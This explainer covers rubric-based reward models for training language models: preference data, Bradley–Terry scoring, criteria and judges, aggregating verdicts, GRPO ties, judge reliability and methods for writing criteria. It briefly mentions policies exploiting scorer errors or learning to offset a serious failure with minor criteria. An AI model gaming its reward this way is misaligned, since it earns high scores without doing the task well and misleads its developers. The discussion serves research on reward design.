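# Rubric-based reward models and the cost of choosing their criteria

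## Preference data, reward models and rubrics

A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model produces answers and shifts toward those that score well. Every answer needs a score, and people cannot read answers as fast as a model writes them. In the early 2020s, the usual reward model was a neural network that turned each answer into one number. A rubric-based reward model instead has a second language model check the answer against written statements, such as "the answer gives a source for every figure", and builds the score from the results. The number of plausible statements is unlimited and each check takes computing time, so choosing which statements to use has become a research problem of its own.

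### Learning a score from comparisons

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one of which someone has marked as better. An influential early example is OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine supplies 36. The researchers then removed a language model's final layer and trained the model to output one number for any prompt and answer.

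The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, connects these numbers to people's choices. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The probability that A wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives about 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives about 0.95. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that A wins. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log P over all pairs, where P is the probability it assigns to the marked answer. A pair ranked correctly with a gap of 1 contributes a loss of 0.31, and the same gap in the wrong direction contributes 1.31, so confident mistakes account for most of the correction. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, so a score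 of 4 has no meaning on its own. The InstructGPT team set the zero point at the average score of answers that labelers had written.

InstructGPT's policy, the language model being trained, received the reward model's score for each answer, minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point. The penalty was meant to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned score. Such errors were certain to exist because the labels were noisy. Two trained labelers agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. Reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose comparisons they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time, and the choices of other labelers 69.6 percent of the time.

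### What a single number leaves out

A reward model can give the same score, say 2.1, to an accurate but curt answer and a friendly but wrong one. The score doesn't show which qualities raised it, so a developer whose policy starts to behave oddly cannot look up what was rewarded. The training data are little help either. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody can feasibly summarise the combined effect of tens of thousands of preference labels, even when a company publishes them.

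A scalar reward model, a trained network that outputs one number and no reasons, can also learn to reward the wrong features even when its labels are correct. If longer answers won more often in the training data, the network lowers its loss by rewarding length. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists length, formatting quirks and annotator biases among the artifacts such models tend to overfit to. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects preference pairs on which such shortcuts fail, including pairs where the worse answer is at least one and a half times as long or has the better layout. Three scalar reward models got between 47 and 50 percent of the pairs right, which is about chance.

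Zhang and colleagues selected their pairs for difficulty, so a model that scores at chance on them may still be fairly accurate on ordinary pairs. RM-R1, a reward model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it decides, reached only 44.6 percent, so the scalar format is not the only cause of low accuracy. Free-form reasoning apparently does not help much when nothing specifies in advance what it should address.

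For some tasks, developers don't need a model of preferences. They run unit tests on a program, or compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, and use pass or fail as the reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *RubricHub* (2026) notes, the method requires a clear ground truth, and a travel plan or a letter of condolence has none. Gunjal and colleagues observe that a verifiable reward is formally a rubric with a single criterion. Rubric-based rewards also rely on checks, but a program doesn't have to be able to perform them. A language model does the checking instead, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

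### Criteria, rubrics, judges and verdicts

In a hypothetical case, someone enters the prompt "Plan a half-day walking tour of the old town for my parents, who are in their late seventies" and prefers answer A to answer B. The prompt extends an example from Zhang and colleagues, who note that a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. Answer A is one plain paragraph describing a level route along the river from the main bridge, with four stops and a bench or café at each. Answer B has headings and bullet points, and lists nine sights with their opening times. Its route starts at the station and climbs two hundred steps to the castle without a pause.

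| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | On the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The route offers a place to sit at least once an hour. | met | not met | right |
| 2. The route avoids long stairs and steep climbs. | met | not met | right |
| 3. The answer names a starting point. | met | met | tie |
| 4. The answer gives opening times for the sights. | not met | met | wrong |

Each of the four statements is a criterion, which an answer can meet or fail. Together they form a rubric, a finite set of criteria, possibly weighted, used together to judge answers. The judge is the language model that applies criteria to answers, and a verdict is its result for one criterion. On a single answer, the verdict is "met" or "not met". On a preference pair, the verdict is "right" if the criterion favours the answer the person marked, "wrong" if it favours the other, and "tie" if it favours neither.

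The last two rows show that criteria are hard to choose because they can have faults that aren't visible from their wording alone. Criterion 4, on opening times, is sensible for a tour plan, but on this pair it favors the worse answer. Criterion 3 is just as sensible, but it takes the judge time to check on both answers and doesn't separate them.

Gunjal and colleagues write a criterion as a function that maps a prompt and an answer to 0 or 1. This notation leaves out the judge, but different judges can reach different verdicts when they apply the same criterion to the same answer. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) compared the verdicts of models of four sizes with labels the researchers had assigned by hand. Mean accuracy was 44 percent for the smallest model and 94 percent for the largest.

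Published definitions of a rubric mostly agree. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, require criteria to be explicit, organised, separable and independently checkable. RubricBench's annotators followed a stricter protocol, writing two to ten yes/no items per prompt, each with one constraint, without seeing any answers. Hiding the answers matters because an annotator who had read a pair of them might add "the tour has fewer than five stops", which fits that pair but has little to do with the request. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, also define a rubric as a set of criteria for a prompt, but their judge reads the whole set alongside both answers and returns one overall preference. This is one of several ways to turn criteria into a reward.

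### Prompt-specific and general rubrics

The walking-tour rubric is prompt-specific, which means it was written for one prompt. It would be useless for a request to repair a spreadsheet formula. A general rubric is used for many prompts. It might contain the criterion "The answer suits the abilities of the people it is for", which applies to the elderly parents and also to a beginner who asks about spreadsheets, but the judge has to work out that the parents need benches. A person can read a general rubric once and approve it. Prompt-specific rubrics have to be written for every prompt, and in large-scale training another language model nearly always writes them.

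In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) place general and prompt-specific rubrics on one scale, using notation from Bayesian statistics. A general rubric corresponds to a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), fixed before anyone has seen the prompt, while a prompt-specific rubric comes from the conditional distribution P(R | x), where x is the prompt. Rubrics for a whole domain, such as medicine, fall in between. Shan and Shao offer this as a common notation for sorting methods, but caution that it does not imply that every system that revises its own criteria performs exact Bayesian updating.

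Gunjal and colleagues trained one policy against a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", and others against rubrics written for each prompt, and the policy trained on the fixed list did worse. They attribute the difference to requirements and common mistakes that generic criteria miss. However, the experiment tested one short list with equal weights, and a more carefully chosen general rubric might have done better.

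Many authors use "rubric" for a single criterion as well as for a set of criteria. In RubricBench, the annotation guide defines a rubric as two to ten items, but a results table shows that one method averages 13.2 "rubrics" per prompt, meaning 13.2 criteria. Other names for a criterion include "principle", "checklist item" and "proposition", and a general rubric may be called a "constitution".

### Origins

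The term "rubric" comes from educational measurement, where teachers and examiners use rubrics to make grading consistent. Researchers began using written rules to train language models around 2022. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, set out to train a harmless assistant using a short list of principles instead of human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles for the reinforcement learning stage, one of which was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. For each pair of answers, a language model chose the one that better fitted a randomly drawn principle. These 182,831 comparisons, together with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, were used to train an ordinary scalar reward model. Anyone could read the principles, but the reward model still gave the policy only a single score, with no explanation.

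Bai and colleagues judged qualitatively that labels from all 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than labels from one principle. In an earlier stage, in which the model criticised and revised its own answers, the number of principles made no significant difference to harmlessness scores. They acknowledged choosing the principles in a "fairly ad hoc" way.

Two years later Mu and colleagues at OpenAI objected that an instruction like "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judging model too much discretion. They split the desired behaviour into narrow yes/no propositions, such as that a refusal contains a short apology or that the answer uses judgmental language. A language model estimated the probability that each proposition was true. A weighted sum of these estimates was added directly to the score from a scalar reward model for helpfulness, so no second network had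 to be trained on the rules first. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, the method scored 97.1, compared with 95.8 for a baseline trained for helpfulness alone and 91.7 for training on human safety labels. Mu and colleagues used just 518 hand-labelled answers to tune the judge's instructions, but their rules covered only when to refuse, when to comply, and in what tone.

Prompt-specific rubrics became prominent in 2025, first for testing models. In May of that year OpenAI released HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own physician-written rubric, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The work involved 262 physicians and produced 48,562 criteria, according to Chen and colleagues. TechRound explains that each criterion carries up to ten points, or a penalty for harmful content,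 and that a judge based on GPT-4.1 applies it. Two months later Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, used similar rubrics for training. Language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt while shown a reference answer, and a small policy was trained on the resulting verdicts. The best variant improved HealthBench scores by up to 31 percent, in relative terms, over training with a judge that rated answers from 1 to 10. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, was the judge in both training and testing, which may have inflated the result. That problem doesn't affect the gain of up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. By August 2026 Shan and Shao's taxonomy listed nineteen methods, most of them from the preceding two years.

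### The benchmarks

Most papers on rubrics report accuracy on a few public tests, measured as how often a method ranks the better answer above the worse one. *RewardBench* (2024) consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor with new human prompts, on which models score about 20 points lower. Most of its cases have one chosen answer and three rejected ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so guessing yields 25 percent instead of 50. RM-Bench measures whether a reward model detects small content errors and is unaffected by differences in style (*Sailing by the Stars*, 2025). JudgeBench pairs an objectively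 correct answer with a wrong one for difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

RubricBench adds human-written criteria to each of its 1,147 pairs. A researcher can run the same judge twice, once with model-generated criteria and once with the human ones, to distinguish errors caused by bad criteria from those caused by bad judging. HealthBench grades single answers rather than preference pairs, but its physician-written rubrics allow a similar comparison. *Rubricon* (2026), a system for generating rubrics, scores the same answers with its own criteria and with the physicians', and reports how closely the two rankings agree.

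## How separate verdicts become one reward

Reinforcement learning needs one number for each answer, but checking an answer against a rubric produces a list of verdicts. To turn the list into a number, a developer has to decide whether the judge sees one answer or two at a time, whether it can give partial credit, whether it considers the criteria separately or together, and how much each criterion counts.

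### Collecting the verdicts

Comparing answers in pairs suits preference data, but in training it can take many more judgments than scoring each answer separately. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt, which would take 16 judgments to score separately but 120 to compare in every pair. An overall preference also doesn't show which criteria decided it.

For these reasons, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, have the judge check one answer against one criterion at a time, then compare the totals to get preferences. They also tested Rubric-RM, which is built to compare pairs of answers. On two test sets, its best versions picked the answer that scored higher on GPT-4o's verdicts in 32 and 49 percent of pairs, or 58 and 67 percent if unreadable outputs are excluded. A much smaller judge that scored single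 answers reached 92 and 89 percent, but it had an advantage because Xie and colleagues had trained it on GPT-4o's verdicts.

Most systems use verdicts of 0 or 1. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, also allows 0.5 for partial credit. It runs the judge three times and keeps the median verdict for each criterion. Finer grades can come from the judge's probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a program can read how likely "Yes" and "No" were instead of using only the word the model produced. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses log P(Yes) − log P(No). This score is positive when the judge considers the criterion more likely met than not, and it moves further from zero as the judge's confidence increases.

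If each criterion gets its own call, the judge has to process the prompt and the answer again every time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still uses separate calls for its main results because of halo effects. Human graders who are impressed by one quality tend to mark up the others, and researchers have found related effects in language models. A joint call, which presents the whole rubric once and asks for a verdict on each criterion, takes less computation. Set-conditioned judging also presents the whole rubric at once, but the judge returns only an overall decision.

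Evidence on the accuracy of separate and joint calls is mixed. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, found separate calls more accurate when judges checked whether answers had followed instructions. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, separate calls were less accurate when judges had to explain their verdicts. They lowered macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts each type of verdict equally, by an average of 3.0 points across twelve judges. Without explanations, the difference was 0.2 points. The type of criterion may matter, since *PRIMEAPE*'s criteria are broad qualities such as relevance and naturalness, while *RubricEval*'s are narrow requirements taken from the instructions.

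### The weighted sum

Let v_j be the verdict on criterion j and w_j its weight. Additive aggregation scores an answer by the weighted sum, which developers usually divide by the total weight:

$$R = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j v_j \qquad\qquad R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j v_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j}$$

When all the weights are positive, the normalised score runs from 0 to 1, so a prompt with twenty criteria doesn't produce larger rewards than a prompt with seven. Some rubrics also include penalties, which have negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) divides by the sum of the positive weights only, then clips the result to between 0 and 1.

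Negative weights are easy to get wrong. One chemistry rubric from Gunjal and colleagues requires the answer not to apply a rule for ionic compounds to boric acid, and gives this criterion a weight of −1. If the weight is taken literally, an answer that avoids the mistake loses a point. Gunjal and colleagues counted avoiding a pitfall as a gain in their own experiments, and Xie and colleagues dropped the minus signs when they reused the data.

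The simplest method gives every criterion the same fixed weight. Rubric authors can also choose the weights, as HealthBench's physicians did, or a program can learn them from preference data. Some methods lower the weights of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weighted sum with a statistical model from exam scoring.

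Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence when scores are graded. Suppose a judge gives about +10 to answers that name a starting point and −10 to answers that don't, but only +2 or −1 depending on whether the route suits elderly walkers. The starting point then moves the total by 20, and suitability for elderly walkers moves it by 3. Fan and colleagues call each of these differences the criterion's reward gain. They tried using the reference labels to equalise the gains on PointRubric, Xie and colleagues' dataset with six criteria and four answers per prompt, but the share of prompts with all answers in the right order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent. This was partly because dividing a criterion's scores by a small gain also magnifies their random error. Their own method instead limits how far any one criterion can separate two answers.

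A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious failure by meeting several minor criteria, and a policy can learn to exploit this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a plain sum ignores dependencies between criteria. For example, it scores "the directions from the starting point are correct" separately from whether the answer names a starting point, even though the first criterion means little if the second isn't met.

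### Explicit and implicit aggregation

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of producing the reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately and a program computes the normalised weighted sum. A language model had labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers set the weights for these labels by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. In implicit aggregation, which is set-conditioned judging, the judge reads the prompt, the answer and the whole rubric, then gives one rating from 1 to 10.

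Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall and produced the gains on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond mentioned earlier. (The abstract of the first version gave the HealthBench gain as 28 percent instead of 31 because they had measured it on a subset of 1,000 prompts.) Explicit aggregation also beat the untrained model. They describe its fixed weights as potentially brittle and hard to tune, but easier to interpret, and leave the choice between the two methods to practitioners.

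The experiment doesn't show why the implicit version did better, because the two methods differ in who does the weighting, whether the judge sees all the criteria together, and the scale on which it answers. Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the exact weights matter little and that the range of criteria matters more. Removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 percent.

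The rubric's benefit also depended on the judge model. When Qwen-7B-Instruct supplied the rewards, the rubric raised the trained policy's score from 22.0 to 26.7 percent. With the 14-billion-parameter version, it raised the score by only 0.1 points.

### When criteria repeat each other

Additive aggregation does not account for overlap between criteria. Suppose someone asks for a cake recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and the rubric has three criteria: the recipe contains no nuts (weight 3), it gives an oven temperature (weight 2), and the tone is friendly (weight 1). Answer A has no nuts and gives the temperature, but its tone is brusque. Answer B has no nuts and is friendly, but it leaves out the temperature.

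| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recipe contains no nuts. | 3 | met | met |
| The recipe gives an oven temperature. | 2 | met | not met |
| The tone is friendly. | 1 | not met | met |
| **Score** | **6** | **5** | **4** |
| *Added:* The answer sounds warm. | 1 | not met | met |
| *Added:* The answer reads like a note from a friend. | 1 | not met | met |
| **New score** | **8** | **5** | **6** |

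Under the original rubric, A beats B by 5 points to 4, out of a possible 6. After someone adds two paraphrases of the tone criterion, B wins by 6 to 5, out of a possible 8. The answers and the judge's reading of them are the same, and each new criterion looks harmless, but counting tone three times has reversed the preference. One paraphrase would have produced a tie at 5. Normalising doesn't help, because it divides both scores by the same total.

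Tone now has an effective weight of 3, more than the temperature and as much as the allergy. A quality's effective weight is the total weight of the criteria that measure it, so whoever chooses the criteria also sets the effective weights. A language model that writes twenty criteria for a prompt can easily produce several about tone.

### Ties and the training signal

The usual training algorithm in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of G answers to a prompt, and each answer gets an advantage, a measure of how it compares with the rest of the group:

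$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If two answers tie, they get the same advantage, so the algorithm can't favour the better one. If the whole group ties, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the prompt, although the developer has still paid to generate and judge every answer.

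Ties are most common when the reward is a single yes or no. If each answer passes independently with probability p, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that all G answers in a group get the same result as p^G + (1−p)^G. For groups of eight, this is under 1 percent when half the answers pass and 43 percent when nine in ten do. The training signal therefore fades as the policy improves. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of answers with zero advantage rose from about 40 to 69 percent during training of a 7-billion-parameter model on right-or-wrong rewards.

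A rubric reduces ties because it allows more possible scores, but different sets of verdicts can still add up to the same total. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 give eight combinations of verdicts but only seven totals, because meeting the first criterion alone gives the same total as meeting the other two. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) notes that every combination gets its own reward only if all the sums differ, as they do with weights of 4, 2 and 1. Equal weights give the fewest possible totals, with only seven for the 64 combinations of six criteria.

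On PointRubric, with Mistral-7B as the judge, Fan and colleagues found that the reward put all the answers in the right order for 75.3 percent of prompts when it used graded scores, but for only 31.4 percent when they rounded each score to met or not met. Their measure somewhat exaggerates the difference because it counts a tie as an error when one answer really meets more criteria, but doesn't count it as an error when graded scores separate two answers that meet equally many.

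*Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues, 2026) keeps binary verdicts but reshapes the total so that partial success earns a range of rewards. It also leaves out prompts with very few criteria. After reinforcement learning, its 14-billion-parameter model improved from 36.2 to 50.2 percent on heart-related HealthBench questions. This gain includes the effect of the training as a whole, not only of the reshaped reward.

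### How reliable single verdicts are

Averaging verdicts cancels some of their errors. If the errors are independent and the criteria have equal weights, the random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of criteria. Errors with a common cause, such as a judge's bias toward confident prose, don't cancel. A judge is also likely to make the same error on three paraphrases of one criterion.

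Pan and colleagues tested individual verdicts with a benchmark of 3,486 cases, each containing an instruction, an answer and one criterion. A case is "easy" if four judge models agreed on it after a second look, and "hard" if they still disagreed but two stronger models then gave the same verdict. GPT-4o, a common choice of judge, scored 84.4 percent on the easy cases and 56.0 percent on the hard ones, where guessing would give 50. OpenAI's o3 did best on the hard cases, with 84.8 percent, but it had helped set the reference labels. Those labels are also imperfect, since people agreed with them in 85 percent of a sample of 160.

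Verdicts were more reliable when all four judges agreed. On a separate set of 506 cases labelled by people, unanimous verdicts were right 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent for majority votes when the judges disagreed.

Xie and colleagues tested whether small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, judge well enough to be used in training. They obtained verdicts in three ways: by having the model write them, by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", and by using a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They used GPT-4o's verdicts both to train the probes and to score all three methods. On science questions, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a macro-F1 of 0.44 with written verdicts, 0.45 with probabilities and 0.84 with a probe. Its activations apparently contained much of the information needed for a verdict, even though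 its written verdicts were unreliable. The researchers also checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts on PointRubric themselves and found 90.9 percent agreement, weighted by criterion.

They then trained a policy with each judge. Training with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594. Judging took 10.7 times as long with the larger model, but the full training run took only 1.26 times as long. GPT-4o graded the final answers, which may have favoured the probe because it had been trained to copy GPT-4o.

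More accurate judges did not always train better policies. The 8-billion-parameter probe had the highest macro-F1 on fixed answers, 0.864, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.506. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers scores close to the extremes, so scores varied too little within each group. If so, confident verdicts can weaken training much as ties do. The result comes from one policy model and one set of science prompts.

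Set-conditioned judging also depends on the choice of judge. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with five different judges, using the same rubrics and implicit aggregation. The policy scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterward, depending on the judge. The difference between the best and worst judges was about as large as the gain from training with the worst.

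Averaging two judges' ratings didn't solve the problem. Two judges that scored 0.296 and 0.338 individually scored 0.307 together. Liu and colleagues gave more weight to confident judges. A judge that puts all its probability on a rating of 4 gets full weight, while one that is evenly split between 2 and 4 gets half. They also neutralised any answer on which the judges differed by more than 1.2 points on a five-point scale, by replacing its reward with the average for the rest of the group. Combining both changes, with a different pair of judges, gave the best HealthBench score, 0.364.

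That gain may be partly luck. In a test on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, the score was 0.301 with a slightly stricter threshold for disagreement, 0.330 with the chosen one and 0.273 with a slightly looser one. This uneven pattern suggests that results vary considerably between training runs. On GPQA-Diamond, where Liu and colleagues repeated training five times, the score was 0.412, compared with 0.406 for the best single judge, and the difference was not statistically significant.

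### What stored verdicts can predict

If the judge checks each criterion in a separate call, a developer can store the verdicts in a table and use them to score any smaller rubric without running the judge again. In the cake example, removing all the tone criteria leaves A with 5 out of 5 and B with 3 out of 5. The developer can also reuse the verdicts after changing the weights, or with some rules that aren't additive, such as setting the reward to zero when an essential criterion fails, because these calculations use only the separate verdicts.

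Verdicts from a joint call are less reusable. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared the verdicts judges gave when shown one criterion with those they gave when shown the full rubric, using HealthBench answers with up to ten criteria each. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways for 88.7 percent of criteria, but all the verdicts matched for only 36 percent of answers. Repeated runs of the same judge agreed at least 98 percent of the time, so random variation can't explain the differences. Reordering the criteria could also change a verdict. A verdict from a joint call therefore depends partly on the rest of the rubric, and adding up such verdicts for a subset of criteria gives only an estimate of the score the judge would give if shown that subset alone.

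A set-conditioned judge gives one rating for the whole set of criteria, so there are no separate verdicts to store. If it rates an answer 7 out of 10 after reading three criteria, we can't tell from the rating what it would have been with two of them. The judge therefore has to assess every answer again for each new rubric. Twenty candidate criteria can form more than a million rubrics. With a separate call for each criterion, twenty verdicts per answer are enough to compute the additive score under all of them.

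## How candidate criteria are written and checked

A table of stored verdicts is useful only once the criteria exist. Most methods use a language model to write them from preference pairs, then test the criteria and discard those that fail.

### Asking why one answer won

In the basic procedure, a developer shows a language model a prompt and two answers, tells it which answer a person preferred, and asks why. The model turns its explanation into a criterion. A judge that hasn't seen the preference label then compares the two answers using that criterion, and the developer keeps the criterion only if the judge picks the preferred answer. This last step, called the label-consistency check, can be applied to a single criterion or a whole rubric.

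For the walking-tour pair, the model's explanation might be that answer A lets the parents avoid the castle steps, which gives the criterion "The route avoids long stairs and steep climbs". The judge picks A using this criterion, so the developer keeps it. The criterion "The answer gives opening times for the sights" leads the judge to pick B, so the developer drops it.

But "The route follows a river" would also pass, although nothing suggests that the person cared about rivers. Two long answers differ in dozens of ways, so a model that is told which answer won can always find a difference that favours the winner. When the judge then picks A, this confirms only that the difference exists, and the person may have preferred A for unrelated reasons.

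It is better to test a criterion on pairs of answers that its writer never saw. If an irrelevant criterion favours the preferred answer half the time on such pairs, it has a 1 in 32 chance of getting five in a row right and a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten. The pair that produced the criterion doesn't count, because the writer chose the criterion to fit it. Unseen pairs are scarce for prompt-specific criteria, since many datasets hold only two answers to each prompt.

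The check also passes a useless rubric whenever the judge would have picked the right answer without it, and it rejects a sound criterion if the judge misapplies it or the label is doubtful. Some methods therefore go beyond a single check. Auto-Rubric sends failed criteria back for rewriting, while others split broad criteria into narrower ones or revise them while the policy is training.

### Testing principles on many pairs

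General criteria are easier to test, because every pair in a dataset can serve as a fresh one. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, built an early method on this basis. Constitutional AI starts with written principles and uses them to produce preference labels. Findeis and colleagues started with the labels and looked for principles that would let a language model reproduce them:

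$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here c is a set of at most n principles, p_o is the list of original preferences, and p_M(c) is the list of choices that model M makes when given c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two lists match.

Their algorithm only approximates this maximum. A model first proposes several principles for each pair, using two differently worded prompts to get a wider range. Many proposals are near-duplicates, so the program converts them to embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar texts close together), groups these into clusters, and keeps one random principle from each. A model then applies each remaining principle to the training pairs, voting for the first answer, the second, or "not relevant". The program discards principles that are relevant to fewer than 10 percent of pairs, which would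 exclude one like "The route follows a river". It ranks the rest by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n.

Because clustering comes before testing, a random draw can discard a good principle. Findeis and colleagues warn against using too few clusters for this reason. The votes measure each principle separately, but the final judge reads the whole set and makes one decision, which is called set-conditioned judging. A principle's tally therefore doesn't show how much it contributes alongside the others.

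The main experiment used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labeled by four people. GPT-4o agreed with most of these labels without any principles, which left little room for improvement, and it performed roughly as well with the extracted principles. Findeis and colleagues then reversed every label, extracted principles from 65 of the reversed pairs, and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o agreed with the reversed labels 66 percent of the time with the principles and 27 percent without them. Because its own preferences favored the original labels, the improvement must have come from the principles. They did not fully capture the reversed preferences, since reversing GPT-4o's unaided choices would have given about 73 percent agreement. With 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, agreement was 61 percent with the principles and 34 percent without them.

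GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even with the principles GPT-4o wrote. Criteria that pass a test with one judge can therefore fail to help another.

### Contrasting answers to one prompt

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generated prompt-specific rubrics at scale. Its rubric writer sees a prompt and its answers, ranked by preference. It extracts hard rules, such as a word limit, that the prompt states. It also writes principles, which describe unstated qualities that separate the better answers from the worse ones.

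The instructions are meant to prevent criteria that fit only the examples. The writer must first list concrete differences, then restate each one as a universal principle. Any item that mentions a specific name, fact or topic is invalid. This rule would exclude a criterion that mentions a particular river, but not "The response should be concise", which the writer could derive as easily from an accidental difference in length as from a real preference for brevity.

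For the label-consistency check, a judge uses the whole rubric to compare every pair of answers to a prompt. The researchers keep the rubric if the judge gets at least half of the pairs right, then remove any pairs the judge got wrong. When a prompt has only two answers, the only pair to test is the one the rubric was written from. Four answers make six pairs, but the threshold is still lenient, since a rubric would pass about 66 percent of the time if the judge guessed at random on each pair.

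The judge's own ability weakens the check further. Liu, Xu and colleagues describe using one model to write and check rubrics, but their settings list GPT-4.1-Mini as the writer and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge. Without a rubric, this judge averaged 64.9 percent on ten preference tests, so a rubric that had no influence on it might pass about as often.

Many of the labels also come from models rather than people. For the science and medical prompts, two scalar reward models ranked the answers. A rubric that reproduces those rankings may also reproduce the reward models' biases, such as favoring longer answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets.

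Rubric-RM, the pairwise system that did poorly in the tests of small judges described earlier, was trained on this data. It uses two 8-billion-parameter models. The writer produces a rubric from the prompt alone, and the judge uses that rubric to compare two answers. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1 on the ten tests. The same base model, given instructions but no training, averaged 57.7, and the best 7-billion-parameter judge in the comparison, a version of RM-R1, averaged 61.7. Training improved both the writer and the judge, so the 12.4-point gain over the base model doesn't measure the rubric's effect alone.

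Rubrics from GPT-4.1-Mini raised the Gemini judge's average score from 64.9 to 71.3. Almost half of this increase came from one part of RewardBench 2 that tests precise instructions, where the score rose from 13.2 to 42.5. But on RewardBench's ordinary chat prompts, the rubrics lowered accuracy from 89.6 to 79.6 percent. Written criteria seem to help most when the prompt contains explicit requirements that a judge might overlook.

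In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that asking for a rubric in one step produces too many criteria. Most of the 35,600 OpenRubrics samples they counted have at least seven. When they removed a few criteria at random from the training rubrics and retrained the reward model, validation accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from 95.65 percent. The criteria may well repeat each other, although a loss would be hard to detect with accuracy so close to 100 percent.

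Their method compares the answers before it writes any criteria. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, examines each answer on the dimensions that matter for the prompt, such as logical consistency or safety, and must support every observation with quotes from the prompt and the answer. It then uses its observations on both answers to write a short rubric explaining the difference between them. The rubric goes through the label-consistency check. Liu, Yan and colleagues trained a smaller model to write rubrics, using rubrics for just 3,000 prompts.

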